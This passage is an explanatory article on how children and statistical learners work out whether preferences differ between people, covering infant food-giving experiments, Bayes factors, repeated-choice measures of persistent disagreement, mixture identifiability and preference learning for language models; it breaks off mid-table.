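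Experiment 2 tests whether the trained infants had only learned to give the adult whatever they didn't want themselves. In its final test the adult liked the infant's own favourite, so an infant following that rule would have given her the wrong food. Seven of 20 did, compared with 15 of 20 who gave away the food they liked less in the first experiment, which makes this explanation unlikely. On its own, though, 13 correct out of 20 is no evidence of learning, because it is close to chance and infants who always hand over their own favourite would also pass. Combining the two final tests gives a more useful comparison. After training with opposite tastes, 28 of 40 infants gave the adult what she liked, whether or not they liked it too, which is about the rate among Repacholi and Gopnik's 18-month-olds (40 of 55).

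The delay is harder to explain. Doan and colleagues had expected the training to help on both tests, but there was no sign of an immediate effect. On the test straight after the training, 13 of the 40 infants who had seen opposite tastes passed, compared with 7 of the 20 who had seen agreement.

An ideal learner would not have needed the extra day. If one adult's three cheers for dogs are treated as three choices of tea, and the other adult's three cheers for trucks as three choices of coffee, the Bayes factor in favour of separate preferences is 8.75 under the flat prior. It would have been 0.44 if both adults had chosen tea three times. A learner that began with a probability of 0.9 on the shared model would be at roughly even odds after one display, and would favour separate preferences by 8.5 to 1 after a second display with unrelated drinks. The infants saw at least that much evidence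 before the first test, although preferences for dogs and for monkeys may be related. Lucas and colleagues' account predicts which group should improve, but it needs something extra to explain the timing.

Doan and colleagues suggest two explanations. The infants may have needed one more piece of evidence, which the test straight after training gave them by showing another adult preference that conflicted with their own. Or they may have needed sleep. In an earlier experiment with an artificial language, 15-month-olds who napped after hearing it were more likely to remember its general pattern a day later. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running everything on one day and letting only half the infants nap.

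When each adult asked for a toy during training, the infants did not reliably give her the kind she had cheered for. They apparently learned that people differ without remembering who liked what. A learner could do this by noticing a disagreement and keeping only the general lesson. But simpler explanations are also possible, such as that the disagreement made the infants pay closer attention to the adult's face the next day.

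With a flat prior on each group's pass rate, the result from the second day favours a real difference between the groups by 8.8 to 1, while the first test favours no difference by 2.8 to 1. If both tests count equally and as independent evidence, as the original prediction would suggest, together they favour an effect of training by only about 3 to 1. Doan and colleagues worried about the small groups, called a replication prudent and reported that one was under way in their laboratory.

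Their pre-tests provide stronger evidence. Across the two experiments, 84 infants aged 14 to 17 months took the test before any training. Of the 76 who gave the adult something, 24 gave her the food she liked. This replicates, in a much larger group, the 1997 finding that younger infants tend to give the food they like themselves. The tendency was weaker than in 1997, when only 1 in 8 gave the adult the food she liked, as one might expect from infants who were on average about a month older. The pre-tests can't show whether infants succeed at 18 months, because they included no infants of that age.

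### How far does a preference extend?

A child who knows that Ana likes tea still has to decide whether Ben likes it too. If the child has seen only Ana's choices, the shared and individual models fit them equally well, so the child has to rely on a prior about whether people share preferences.

Hu and colleagues cite an experiment that reveals this prior in preschoolers. The children watched one or two demonstrators pick objects of a single kind, which made up 18%, 50% or 100% of those available. Children who watched one demonstrator took the choices as a sign of that person's taste alone. When two demonstrators picked the same kind, children expected other members of the demonstrators' group to share the taste. They expected members of a different group to share it only when the kind both demonstrators picked was rare.

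Preschoolers therefore seem to start from the individual model and move towards a shared one when people agree, whereas Lucas and colleagues propose that infants start from the shared model. Bayes' rule requires a move in this direction. If Ana and Ben each take tea five times out of five, the data favour a shared preference by 3.3 to 1. But the children also used groups, which neither model includes. The contents of the box also affected what children thought of the demonstrator's own taste differently than in the earlier experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman.

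The prior also depends on the kind of behaviour. Flanagan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Personal or Is It Social?*, tested 420 American and Chinese children, about four years old on average. Each child watched someone perform a series of actions and then predicted what a new person would do. The experimenters described the actions as showing what the person liked, what an object was called, what it was for, or how a game was played. Children expected the new person to do the same most often for names and least often for likes, with objects' functions and game rules in between. Statistical evidence and culture also affected the predictions, to an extent that varied with the kind of action.

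This is sensible, because if one person calls a cup a "cup", the next person probably will too. It also means that a four-year-old has no single view on whether people are alike. The simulated child at the family table sees only food choices, so the model cannot show how a child would develop different priors about words and tastes.

An observer learns more from agreement when the shared taste is rare. In an office where nearly everyone drinks tea, two tea drinkers may have little else in common, but two people who both insist on cold barley coffee probably have more in common. People seem to act on this. *The rare preference effect* reports that participants preferred to interact with someone who shared a rare preference with them rather than a common one, and that the rarer the preference, the stronger this effect.

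### Personal preference or objective value?

Toddlers might pass the broccoli task without understanding that preferences are personal. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) describe this objection, which they attribute to the psychologist Josef Perner and others. It holds that children under four have only a refined notion of what is objectively desirable. On this view, a toddler gives the adult broccoli because the toddler thinks broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas. The toddler can do this without considering the adult's point of view.

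It is similarly unclear whether the 14-month-olds think that everyone shares their taste or that crackers are simply better. Doan and colleagues point out that both beliefs lead to the same behaviour in their task, and set the question aside.

The difference often doesn't affect predictions of what someone will choose next. "Tea is good for Ana" and "Ana likes tea" both suggest that Ana will choose tea. The predictions differ if "good for" applies to whole classes of people, because a child who thinks broccoli is good for adults should expect the next adult to want it too. Preschoolers don't generalise this way from a single demonstrator. The two adults in the training experiment also disagreed with each other, which a rule about adults in general can't explain. These findings don't establish what an untrained 18-month-old understands.

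Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, tested children on nasty wishes, where objective value would not help them answer. A puppet called Tom told the child that Monkey should tear up a painting that belonged to Frog. Monkey, who couldn't see Tom, put the painting on a shelf instead, and the experimenter asked the child what Tom had wanted. Tearing up someone's painting is not good by any objective standard, so Perner's view predicts that children will struggle with this question until they can also handle false beliefs, at about four. In the false-belief test, a boy puts his ball in one box, a girl moves it while he is away, and the child has to say where the boy will look for it.

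The experiment included 61 German children between two and a half and almost five years old. In the younger half, 21 of 31 passed the test of nasty wishes and only six passed the false-belief test. Of the 25 who failed the false-belief test, 16 passed the test of nasty wishes. Performance on the two tests was not correlated.

The children may simply have repeated Tom's words, but children could also answer the same kind of question about beliefs ("What did she think?") by repeating words, and they usually fail it until about four. Oddly, the younger children did better with nasty wishes than with harmless ones, such as the wish that Monkey should hang up a necklace. Schünemann and colleagues don't know whether this was chance or whether the nasty wishes were more memorable. Some older evidence suggests that young children don't yet understand that preferences are personal. Until about four,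 they tend to say that someone who succeeds in pushing another child off a swing will feel bad, as if a bad outcome couldn't please anyone. Schünemann and colleagues reply that working out someone's emotion takes a step beyond knowing their wish.

On balance, the experiment makes Perner's view less plausible for three-year-olds. But the youngest child tested was 31 months old, so either interpretation of the broccoli task at 18 months is still possible.

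### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

All the broccoli experiments infer what a child believes from the food the child hands over, but the two may differ. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that by 12 months, infants who watch several people act already treat goals as specific to a person. At 14 months, most infants still offer their own favourite food to someone who has just grimaced at it, but they might do so knowing that the person dislikes it.

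The evidence from infants who only watch calls for some caution. *Do infants understand false beliefs?* describes a replication crisis in related research, on whether infants recognize other people's false beliefs, and concludes that it remains an open question whether infants have a rich understanding of other minds.

Parents' estimates put this understanding later than laboratory results do. Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021), in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, asked the parents of about 1,000 children under four whether their child understood, for instance, that other people might like broccoli even if the child didn't. By the parents' estimates, half of children understand this at 28 to 29 months, about ten months later than the age at which most children passed Repacholi and Gopnik's test. Parents may notice the understanding only once a child can talk about it, or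 the laboratory task may be unusually easy because it uses exaggerated faces and only two foods.

Children can also overlook another person's taste long after they have learned that tastes differ. Atance, Belanger and Meltzoff (2010), in *Preschoolers’ understanding of others’ desires*, asked children to pick a present for their mother when her desire differed from theirs. Three- and four-year-olds did worse than five-year-olds. In a second experiment, children did better if they had already got what they wanted themselves. Getting their own toy gave them no evidence about what their mothers like, so a learner that only updates its beliefs from observed choices would not improve. At least part of the error must come from interference by the child's own desire.

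Adults' own preferences also influence how they learn another person's. In experiments, they affected both accuracy and response times. A computational model of the data separated two effects. Participants began by expecting the other person to be like them, and this expectation faded as they saw more choices, as a prior should. Their own tastes also biased the answers they gave, and this bias persisted. If infants have a similar bias, some of their egocentric offers would reflect it and not a belief in shared preferences. The simulated child's offers follow directly from its forecasts, so the simulation would overstate how strongly real infants hold that belief.

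The same participants seemed to benefit from knowing which preferences were popular. Neuroscience News' *How Social Learning Guides Decisions When Preferences Differ* reports that people whose tastes differ from others' still use others' choices as a guide, but trust them less than their own experience. Neither the shared model nor the individual model would produce this partial trust.

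## Why can one choice per person not separate noise from individual differences?

In the training experiment with infants, each adult cheered three times at the same kind of toy. If each had cheered only once, an infant could have attributed their disagreement to a passing mood. A learner that sees many people choose once each has the same problem. It can work out what share of them chose tea, but not whether those who chose coffee generally want coffee or only wanted it that morning.

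### Three offices with the same figures

Imagine three large offices in which 70% of all cups are tea.

- In the wavering office, everyone takes tea with a probability of 0.7.
- In the divided office, 70% of people always take tea and 30% never do.
- In the mixed office, half the people take tea with a probability of 0.9 and the other half with a probability of 0.5.

A researcher stops each person once at the drinks machine and writes down what they took. In every office, each new cup is tea with probability 0.7, whatever the earlier cups were. The records therefore follow the same pattern in every office, whether the researcher stops ten people or ten million. The share of tea is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it, but even unlimited data would not determine how much people differ.

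The difference matters to a machine that pours drinks before people arrive. In the wavering office, pouring tea for everybody is right 70% of the time, and learning about individuals would not improve on that. In the divided office, the machine could be right every time if it had a record of which drink each person prefers. In the mixed office, people differ, but nobody chooses coffee more often than tea, so the machine should still pour tea for everyone.

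Comparing the marginal likelihoods of the shared and individual models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 people each choose one cup, and 70 choose tea. With the flat prior from the earlier examples, the odds are about 430 to 1 in favour of the shared model. This is because the individual model gives each person a separate flat prior, and so an even chance of choosing tea, which predicts about 50 teas. The odds are therefore evidence that the population's average isn't one half, but they don't show whether people differ. If both models treat that average as unknown, with the same flat prior, the odds are exactly even.

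### Asking everyone twice

Now the researcher asks everyone again on another morning and records who gave each answer. In every office, two different people picked at random make different choices with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. Someone who takes tea with probability p makes different choices on the two mornings with probability 2p(1 − p). In the mixed office, this is 0.18 for one half and 0.50 for the other, or 0.34 on average.

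| Office | Two different people disagree | The same person disagrees with herself | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 42% | 42% | 0 |
| Divided | 42% | 0% | 42 points |
| Mixed | 42% | 34% | 8 points |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, derive a general formula for this gap. Code tea as +1 and coffee as −1. Each person then has an average answer m, which equals 2p − 1, and the population has an overall average μ. Persistent disagreement, written τ, is the variance of m across people. The derivation is short:

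- Two answers multiply to +1 if they agree and to −1 if they don't. The probability of disagreement is therefore (1 − the average product)/2.
- Two people picked at random answer independently, so their average product is μ², and they disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2.
- One person's two answers are independent given her own average, so her average product is m². Across the population this comes to μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. People therefore disagree with themselves with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2.
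- Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves τ/2.

μ is 0.4 in all three offices. Persistent disagreement is 0 in the wavering office, 0.84 in the divided one and 0.16 in the mixed one. For each office, the gap in the table is half the persistent disagreement.

This formula makes no assumption about how utilities lead to choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) had already used pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much utility gaps vary across people, but its method does require such an assumption. The method takes the share of people who choose tea both times, subtracts the square of the overall tea share, and divides by the squared slope of the choice curve at the average gap. In the mixed office, with the logit rule at noise level 1, this gives (0.53 − 0.49)/0.1875², or 1.14, and the true variance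 is 1.21. The method approximates the curve by a straight line, so it works for moderate differences. It fails in the divided office, because no finite utility gap makes a person choose tea every time.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that M-estimators, a class that covers most practical learning methods, cannot consistently estimate this variance from anonymous data, where no label shows which choices came from the same person. Strictly, though, a learner doesn't need names if it knows that the same people came back. Suppose the same 100 people each drink one cup every morning. The divided office drinks exactly 70 teas a day, whereas the wavering office's total typically varies by four or five.

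### What a forced choice hides

People may also not care which drink they get. Saravanan and colleagues allow for this by adding a third state, no preference, and assume that anyone in that state who has to choose is equally likely to pick either drink. The share of answers given without a preference is α. They prove that anonymous forced choices determine the average μ but only put outer limits on α and τ.

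The first half of the proof derives those limits. If Ana has no preference on a fraction a of mornings, her average answer is at most 1 − a from zero, and so is its square. Averaging over everyone gives α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². The second half constructs a population for every combination within the limits. τ is zero if everyone is identical, and as large as possible if everyone has a fixed attitude (always tea, always coffee or never any preference). Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value in between.

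With 70% tea, up to 60% of the answers could be coin tosses. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because the wavering office and the divided one produce the same data. Any rule for guessing which office a set of anonymous choices came from will therefore give the answer "divided" equally often in both. If it does so 20% of the time, it is wrong 20% of the time in the wavering office and 80% of the time in the divided one. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

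If the machine had a third button, marked "either", and people used it honestly, the share who pressed it would be α. But the button can't replace asking people twice. In each of the four offices below, 70% of people choose tea when they must choose.

| What people want | Same person disagrees with herself when she must choose | People press "either" when they can |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on 30% | 42% | 0% |
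| 70% of people always want tea and 30% always want coffee | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wants tea on 40% of mornings and doesn't care on the rest | 42% | 60% |
| 40% of people always want tea and 60% never care | 30% | 60% |

A self-disagreement rate of 42% could come from people who waver between real wants or from people who mostly don't care. If nobody presses "either", everyone may be wavering or the office may be divided. To tell the four offices apart, a learner needs to know both the self-disagreement rate and how often people press "either".

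Indifferent people may not split evenly between the options, as a fair coin would. Suppose they take tea because its button is closer. An office where 70% of people choose tea could then be one where 30% always want coffee and nobody prefers tea, so it would be hard to defend a machine that inferred a preference for tea from those choices. Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't identify even the average preference if the learner doesn't know which way indifferent people lean.

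Someone may press the "either" button because the drinks are equally good, because she can't compare them, or because she would rather not answer, and a learner needs separate buttons to distinguish these reasons. She may also press it to avoid the effort of thinking. *TODO* (2024) points out that the standard formula for direct preference optimization, a common way of training language models on human comparisons, cannot handle ties, so a learner that relies on it can't use an "either" answer.

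Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data. They generated three groups of questions with the same average preferences, where the right response was to average out the noise, to personalise, or to ask for more information. A rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than guessing. Adding repeated answers let it identify the questions that needed personalising, but not separate the other two groups. Adding abstentions instead let it identify the questions that needed more information, but not those that needed personalising. With both, it identified all three groups. The simulated people follow the theory's assumptions exactly, so the tests check the algebra but provide no evidence about how real people behave when asked the same question twice.

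### One wavering person or many decided ones

Random utility theory, the older framework that derives the logit rule from a random part in each option's utility, contains the same ambiguity because it does not specify how often people draw the random part. With a utility gap of 0.85 in favour of tea and a noise level of 1, the logit rule gives tea a probability of 0.70. If everyone draws a new random part each morning, the result is the wavering office. But people could also draw it once and keep it for life. Tea would then have the higher total utility for 70% of them, and they would choose it every day, as in the divided office.

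This question goes back to a disagreement between Luce and McFadden about where the randomness in choices comes from. McFadden's equivalence between one person whose tastes keep changing and many people with fixed but different tastes holds only if each of the many people chooses once. Asking the same people to choose again can therefore distinguish the two cases.

The ambiguity does little harm to forecasts of total demand, because the office needs tea for 70 of every 100 cups under either reading. It becomes a problem when forecasting Ana's choices. The mixed logit model covers the cases in between by giving each person lasting tastes and also letting their choices vary from day to day. But with only one tea-or-coffee choice per person, a learner can't tell how much of the variation comes from each source.

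### What a third option adds

A single choice might reveal more if the person had more options to choose from. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show that choices between two options can fail to reveal the hidden types in a population, where each type attaches different weights to the options' features and chooses by the logit rule. In their example, half the people have exactly the opposite weights to the other half. The two halves cancel out for any pair of options, so each option gets 50% of the choices, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

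Suppose the feature is caffeine. Coffee has one unit more than tea, and a herbal infusion has one unit less than tea. Half the office gains 2 in utility for every unit of caffeine, and the other half loses 2.

| Choices | Half like caffeine, half dislike it | Nobody cares about caffeine |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Tea or infusion | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Coffee or infusion | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
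| Coffee, tea or infusion | 44% / 12% / 44% | 33% / 33% / 33% |

When all three drinks are available, tea is a compromise and nobody's favourite, so its low share reveals the split in people's preferences. Choices between only two of the drinks cannot reveal it.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. With at least three options, one choice per person is enough to identify how the weights are distributed across the population under certain conditions. The logit form must be right, and utility must be a weighted sum of features. The menus must vary enough and must not depend on the tastes of the people who see them. A technical condition also rules out populations in which extreme weights are too common.

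A third option also helps in models other than the logit rule. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which utilities are jointly normal and may be correlated, so people who like tea more than average may also like infusions more than average. For three drinks, this model has four unknown numbers once the zero point and the scale are fixed, but choices between pairs supply only three frequencies. Asking people for their favourite of the three supplies two more. The paper proves that this is enough, and that the same kind of data is enough for any larger number of drinks.

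But adding a third option doesn't show whether a difference is noise. The split of 44%, 12% and 44% would also appear if everyone craved caffeine on half of all mornings and avoided it on the other half. The learner can tell that there are two opposite tastes, but not whether they belong to different people or to the same people on different mornings. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that they belong to different people, which they couldn't check with one choice per person. Saravanan and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, because asking twice can establish that people differ persistently and choices from longer menus can then help describe how.

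Chidambaram and colleagues also tested three-way choices in a simulation. They created three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user choose once between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". An algorithm then sorted the users into types and trained a language model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best-matching model picked the preferred phrase 58% of the time for both after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after two-way choices. Guessing would give 50%, and models trained on users' true types reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, two-way choices did slightly better (65% against 63%). The gain for the opposite personalities is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. Some of it may also come from the extra information in each three-way choice, which ranks one phrase above two others.

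A learner can also avoid longer menus by collecting many different two-way choices from each person. The researchers show that this identifies a person's weights if the pairs are varied enough. But the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features, so a realistic model of what people like in a text would require many choices from each person.

### When anonymous choices contradict a single logit model

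Anonymous choices between two options can sometimes rule out a shared logit model. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single logit model cannot represent a mixture of different logit choosers. For example, suppose half the office values tea at 4, coffee at 2 and water at 0, and the other half is indifferent. Then 69% of choices between tea and coffee go to tea, and 69% of choices between coffee and water go to coffee. Under a single logit model, the odds of choosing tea over water are the product of the odds in these two comparisons, so 83% should choose tea, but only 74% do. With enough data, a learner could detect this mismatch without knowing who made each choice.

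The percentages in this office could arise even if everyone had the same preferences. They would be exactly the same in another office where everyone values the drinks at 4, 2 and 0, but on half of all mornings takes one without looking. The learner can reject the single logit model in both offices. It can infer individual differences only if it assumes that each person chooses by the logit rule, and there is good reason to doubt this if people sometimes choose without looking.

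Economists face a similar problem when people overlook some of their options. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of what can be learned under weak assumptions, notes that the same observed choices can fit several preference rankings, each paired with a different pattern of attention. Mild extra assumptions, such as that people who face only two options notice both often enough, can narrow the possibilities substantially.

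Asking each person twice distinguishes the two offices without relying on the logit rule. When the choice is between tea and water, people's two answers differ 27% of the time in the office where half of them are indifferent, and 38% of the time in the office where everyone sometimes fails to look.

### What asking twice takes for granted

The formula for persistent disagreement assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her tastes. Memory can break this assumption. If half the people in the wavering office remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, self-disagreement falls from 42% to 21%. The formula then gives a persistent disagreement of 0.42, even though everyone in the office has the same preferences.

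Changing tastes cause the opposite error. Suppose half the people in the divided office replace their taste between the two questions with a new one drawn at random from the same 70/30 mix. Self-disagreement rises from 0% to 21%, and the formula again gives 0.42, although the true figure on either day is 0.84. A researcher who measured 21% could not tell which of the two offices it came from. With a longer wait before the second question, people are more likely to forget their first answer, but their tastes are also more likely to change.

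The interval between questions also determines what counts as persistent. If Ana slept badly and the researcher asks her at nine and again at ten, her craving for caffeine will look like a stable preference, whereas it will look like noise if the second question comes a week later. Neither interpretation is exactly a mistake, but a machine that plans next month's drinks should use the longer interval.

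People may choose differently for years even if they want the same things. In the divided office, the 30% who always take coffee might simply always press the left-hand button. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement can come from stable nuisance factors, such as people interpreting a task differently, as well as from different values. Two people who compare chatbot answers may disagree consistently because one reads "better" as "more accurate" and the other as "more polite". Asking the same question again would only reproduce the disagreement. The researcher could instead swap the buttons or reword the question, and see whether each person still makes the same choice.

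## How many observations does it take?

Asking people the same question twice can separate noise from individual differences, but how many people to ask, and how often, depends on the purpose. A manager considering a drinks machine that remembers people may only need to find out whether tastes in the office differ. The machine itself would need an estimate of what each person likes. Whoever stocks the cupboard may need to know what share of the staff hardly care which drink they get, but not who they are.

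In the mixed office, half the people take tea with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. The manager needs a few hundred choices in total, the machine needs about 17, all from Ana, and the person stocking the cupboard needs at least three from each of hundreds of people.

### Detecting that people differ

Persistent disagreement in the mixed office is 0.16. Suppose the manager will pay for personalised drinks if the figure is above 0.06, so that the truth clears the threshold by a margin of 0.1. Saravanan and colleagues prove how many repeat pairs (two answers from the same person) guarantee the right decision:

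pairs ≥ (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)

Here Γ is the margin, Q is the number of different questions and δ is the acceptable probability of any mistake. For one question, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 3,200 × ln(120), or about 15,300 pairs. The guarantee also requires four times as many single answers as pairs, because the calculation subtracts the square of the average choice, which must also be estimated accurately. The number of pairs needed per question grows slowly as questions are added, reaching about 37,000 for a thousand questions.

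Few offices have 15,000 people. However, when Saravanan and colleagues simulated combining repeated answers with an "either" button, they used only 2 to 64 pairs per question, with 512 single answers. The smallest margin in those simulations was 0.13, for which the formula gives a minimum of about 9,000 pairs even for a single question.

The formula requires so many pairs because it has to hold for any population. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the answers lie within fixed limits. The proof also requires the repeat data to be accurate to a quarter of the margin. This requirement alone multiplies the number of pairs by 16, because that number grows with the square of the accuracy. A statistician who knew roughly what the mixed office looked like could calculate the spread of the estimate directly, and would find that with about 210 pairs, the estimate falls on the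 correct side of 0.06 in 95% of cases.

The simulations also met a lower standard than 95%. If the average choice is near even and a question's persistent disagreement is 0.02, 64 pairs should correctly place it below the simulations' threshold of 0.15 only about 85% of the time. So the bound is very loose, but less so than the contrast between 9,000 and 64 suggests.

If the manager only wants to rule out the wavering office, where everyone has the same taste, about 180 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the divided office, where nobody changes her answer, six pairs would be enough, because all six would agree less than 4% of the time if everyone were wavering.

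Detection takes fewer choices in total when each person answers more times. Five answers from one person form ten pairs, so about 25 people who choose five times each can replace the 180 people who choose twice, which means about 125 choices instead of 360. In the earlier Bayes factor example, by contrast, the learner compared only two people and needed about 100 mornings from each for strong evidence that an 80% tea drinker and a 60% one differ.

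### Knowing one person

Psychologists face the same problem when judging whether a test score reflects a lasting ability or a good day. They use reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between people. If tea counts as 1 and coffee as 0, a single choice in the mixed office has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. People's tea rates lie 0.2 above or below the average, so stable differences contribute 0.2², or 0.04. The reliability of one choice is therefore 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, and the other 81% of the variance is noise.

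Averaging over several mornings reduces the noise and leaves the stable part alone. After n choices, the noise variance falls from 0.17 to 0.17/n, and the reliability rises to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.17/n). Written in terms of r, the reliability of a single choice, this is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

reliability of n choices = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

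A person's average over ten choices has a reliability of 0.70. It takes 17 choices to reach 0.80, a common target for psychological tests, and 39 to reach 0.90. A reliability of 0.80 means that if everyone in the office made another 17 choices, the two sets of averages would correlate at 0.80. A learner that already knows the office contains these two kinds of people would assign a person to the wrong half 30% of the time after one choice, 6% after ten and 2% after 17.

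Reliability depends on the population as well as on the number of choices. Seventeen choices have a reliability of zero in the wavering office, where there are no stable differences, and a single choice has a reliability of 1 in the divided office. A researcher who measures reliability among people with very different tastes can't assume that the same number of questions will be enough in a more uniform group. The Spearman-Brown formula, like the formula for persistent disagreement, assumes that a person's choices are independent once her taste is fixed.

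Even a reliable record may not be worth collecting. In the mixed office, the machine should pour Ana tea whichever half she belongs to. Her 17 choices therefore become useful only when the tea is running out and someone has to decide who would mind going without.

### Knowing the spread of tastes without knowing anyone's

In the 1960s the psychologist Frederic Lord wanted to know how ability was distributed among people who had each answered only a few test questions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong et al., 2019) traces the modern version of the problem to his work. Plotting each person's share of correct answers gives a distribution that is too wide. With five cups from everyone in the mixed office, the variance of people's tea shares is 0.04 + 0.17/5 = 0.074, nearly twice the 0.04 variance of their true tea rates. Asking more people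 doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same overly wide distribution.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates a better approach with coins. Suppose someone flips a very large number of coins twice each, and a quarter of them land heads twice, a quarter tails twice and the rest once each way. Nearly all of the coins must be fair, because if they had different biases, more than half would have landed the same way twice. So a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair, even though its own two flips make it seem biased.

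The general method uses the moments of people's tea rates, which are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on across the population, where p is one person's rate. Someone with rate p takes tea three times out of three with probability p³, so the share of people who do this estimates the average of p³. With t choices from each person, a learner can estimate the first t moments. It then searches for a distribution over a fine grid of possible tea rates whose moments match these estimates. It can't estimate higher moments, because the probability of every possible record of t choices depends only on the first t moments.

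Tian and colleagues measure an estimate's error by the earth mover's distance, the average distance people's tea rates would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With enough people, their method's error falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of choices observed per person, while the error of the obvious plot falls only as 1/√t. Going from four choices each to 16 therefore halves the plot's error and quarters their method's. No method can get its error below 1/(4t) on every population, however many people take part, because some pairs of populations have the same first t moments but are at least 1/(2t) apart.

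These rates describe how the error shrinks, but the guarantee itself is weak when t is small. Its main term is π/t, which is 0.63 when each person makes five choices. Guessing without any data that everyone's tea rate is 0.5 has a better guarantee, since this guess is never off by more than 0.5. The number of people required also grows exponentially with t. Tian and colleagues nevertheless report that the method works well in practice on data from fields including politics and sport.

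Vinayak and colleagues showed that maximum likelihood, a simpler and older method, does as well. It finds the distribution of tea rates that makes the observed records most probable. Its error is also of order 1/t as long as t is no larger than about the logarithm of the number of people, which is 14 for a million people. For larger t, matching all t moments fails because the high ones are too noisy to estimate. Maximum likelihood still improves, but its error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√(t log N) for N people. Over a wide range of t, no method can achieve a better rate.

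### Three choices for two types

The cupboard question becomes easier if the learner can assume that the office contains only a few types of people, but two choices per person are still too few. In a lopsided office, 80% of people take tea with a probability of 0.8 and the other 20% with a probability of 0.3. Both this office and the mixed one produce the same results over two cups: 53% of people take tea twice, 13% take coffee twice and 34% take one of each. The results first differ when each person chooses a third cup.

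| Teas in three cups | Mixed office | Lopsided office |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| 0 | 6.3% | 7.5% |

A machine that poured tea for everyone would be right in the mixed office, where nobody prefers coffee, but wrong for the fifth of the lopsided office who do. Both offices have a persistent disagreement of 0.16, and the test for whether people differ gives the same result in each, although the manager should treat them differently.

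The learner must find three unknowns, the two tea rates and the share of people who have the first one. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) makes the count explicit. Two choices per person produce three possible totals, but the frequencies of those totals must add up to one, so they supply only two independent equations. A third choice supplies the missing equation. In the mixed office, the first three moments of the tea rate are 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427, and only the true two-type population has those moments.

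With K types, there are 2K − 1 unknowns, made up of K tea rates and K − 1 free shares. Observing t choices per person supplies t equations, which suggests that 2K − 1 choices per person are needed. The statistician Henry Teicher proved in the early 1960s that this number is both necessary and sufficient, as *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) reports. Three types therefore need five choices per person, and ten types need 19. If tastes vary continuously, there is no limit on the number of types, and no fixed number of choices is always enough.

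Longer menus do not increase the number of observations needed per person, and can reduce it considerably. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) proves that 2K − 1 observations per person are enough for K types, regardless of the kind of observation. According to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022), three are enough for any number of types if the types are linearly independent, meaning that no type's pattern of choices is a weighted combination of the others'. At most two types can meet this condition if the menu has only tea and coffee, but up to twenty could if it has twenty drinks.

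All these rules describe what a learner could infer from data on an unlimited number of people. The percentages in the table are so close that a learner would need to observe about 800 people choosing three cups each to tell the two offices apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

The rule of 2K − 1 assumes that the learner keeps asking the same question. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that if the questions vary from person to person, two answers from each person can reveal the whole distribution of tastes, however many types there are. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. With two features, such as caffeine and sugar, a taste is like a direction on a compass, where north means wanting more caffeine and east means wanting more sugar. Asking which of two drinks a person prefers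 divides the compass in half, and the answer shows which half their taste lies in.

If each person answers only one question, an office split between north and south looks the same as one split between east and west, because almost any question cuts either office in half. Two answers from the same person place her in a wedge between two cuts. Suppose the first question asks whether she leans north-east and the second whether she leans north-west. Everyone in the north-south office answers yes to both or no to both, while everyone in the east-west office answers yes to exactly one. With enough different pairs of questions, the learner can divide the compass into arbitrarily narrow wedges.

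This works only if the learner can make up a question for any direction and already knows the form of the noise. The main version of the proof assumes that people make no errors, and the extension to erratic answers assumes a rule such as the logit. Two different questions are therefore an efficient way to map people's tastes once the learner knows how noisy the answers are, but the learner has to ask the same question again to measure that noise.

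### More people or more choices each?

Suppose the office can record at most 1,000 choices. The table shows how well different ways of dividing them would work in the mixed office. A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error.

| People × choices each | Standard error of the average tea rate | Standard error of persistent disagreement (true value 0.16) | Reliability of one person's record | People assigned to the wrong half |
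|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.4 points | no estimate possible | 0.19 | 30% |
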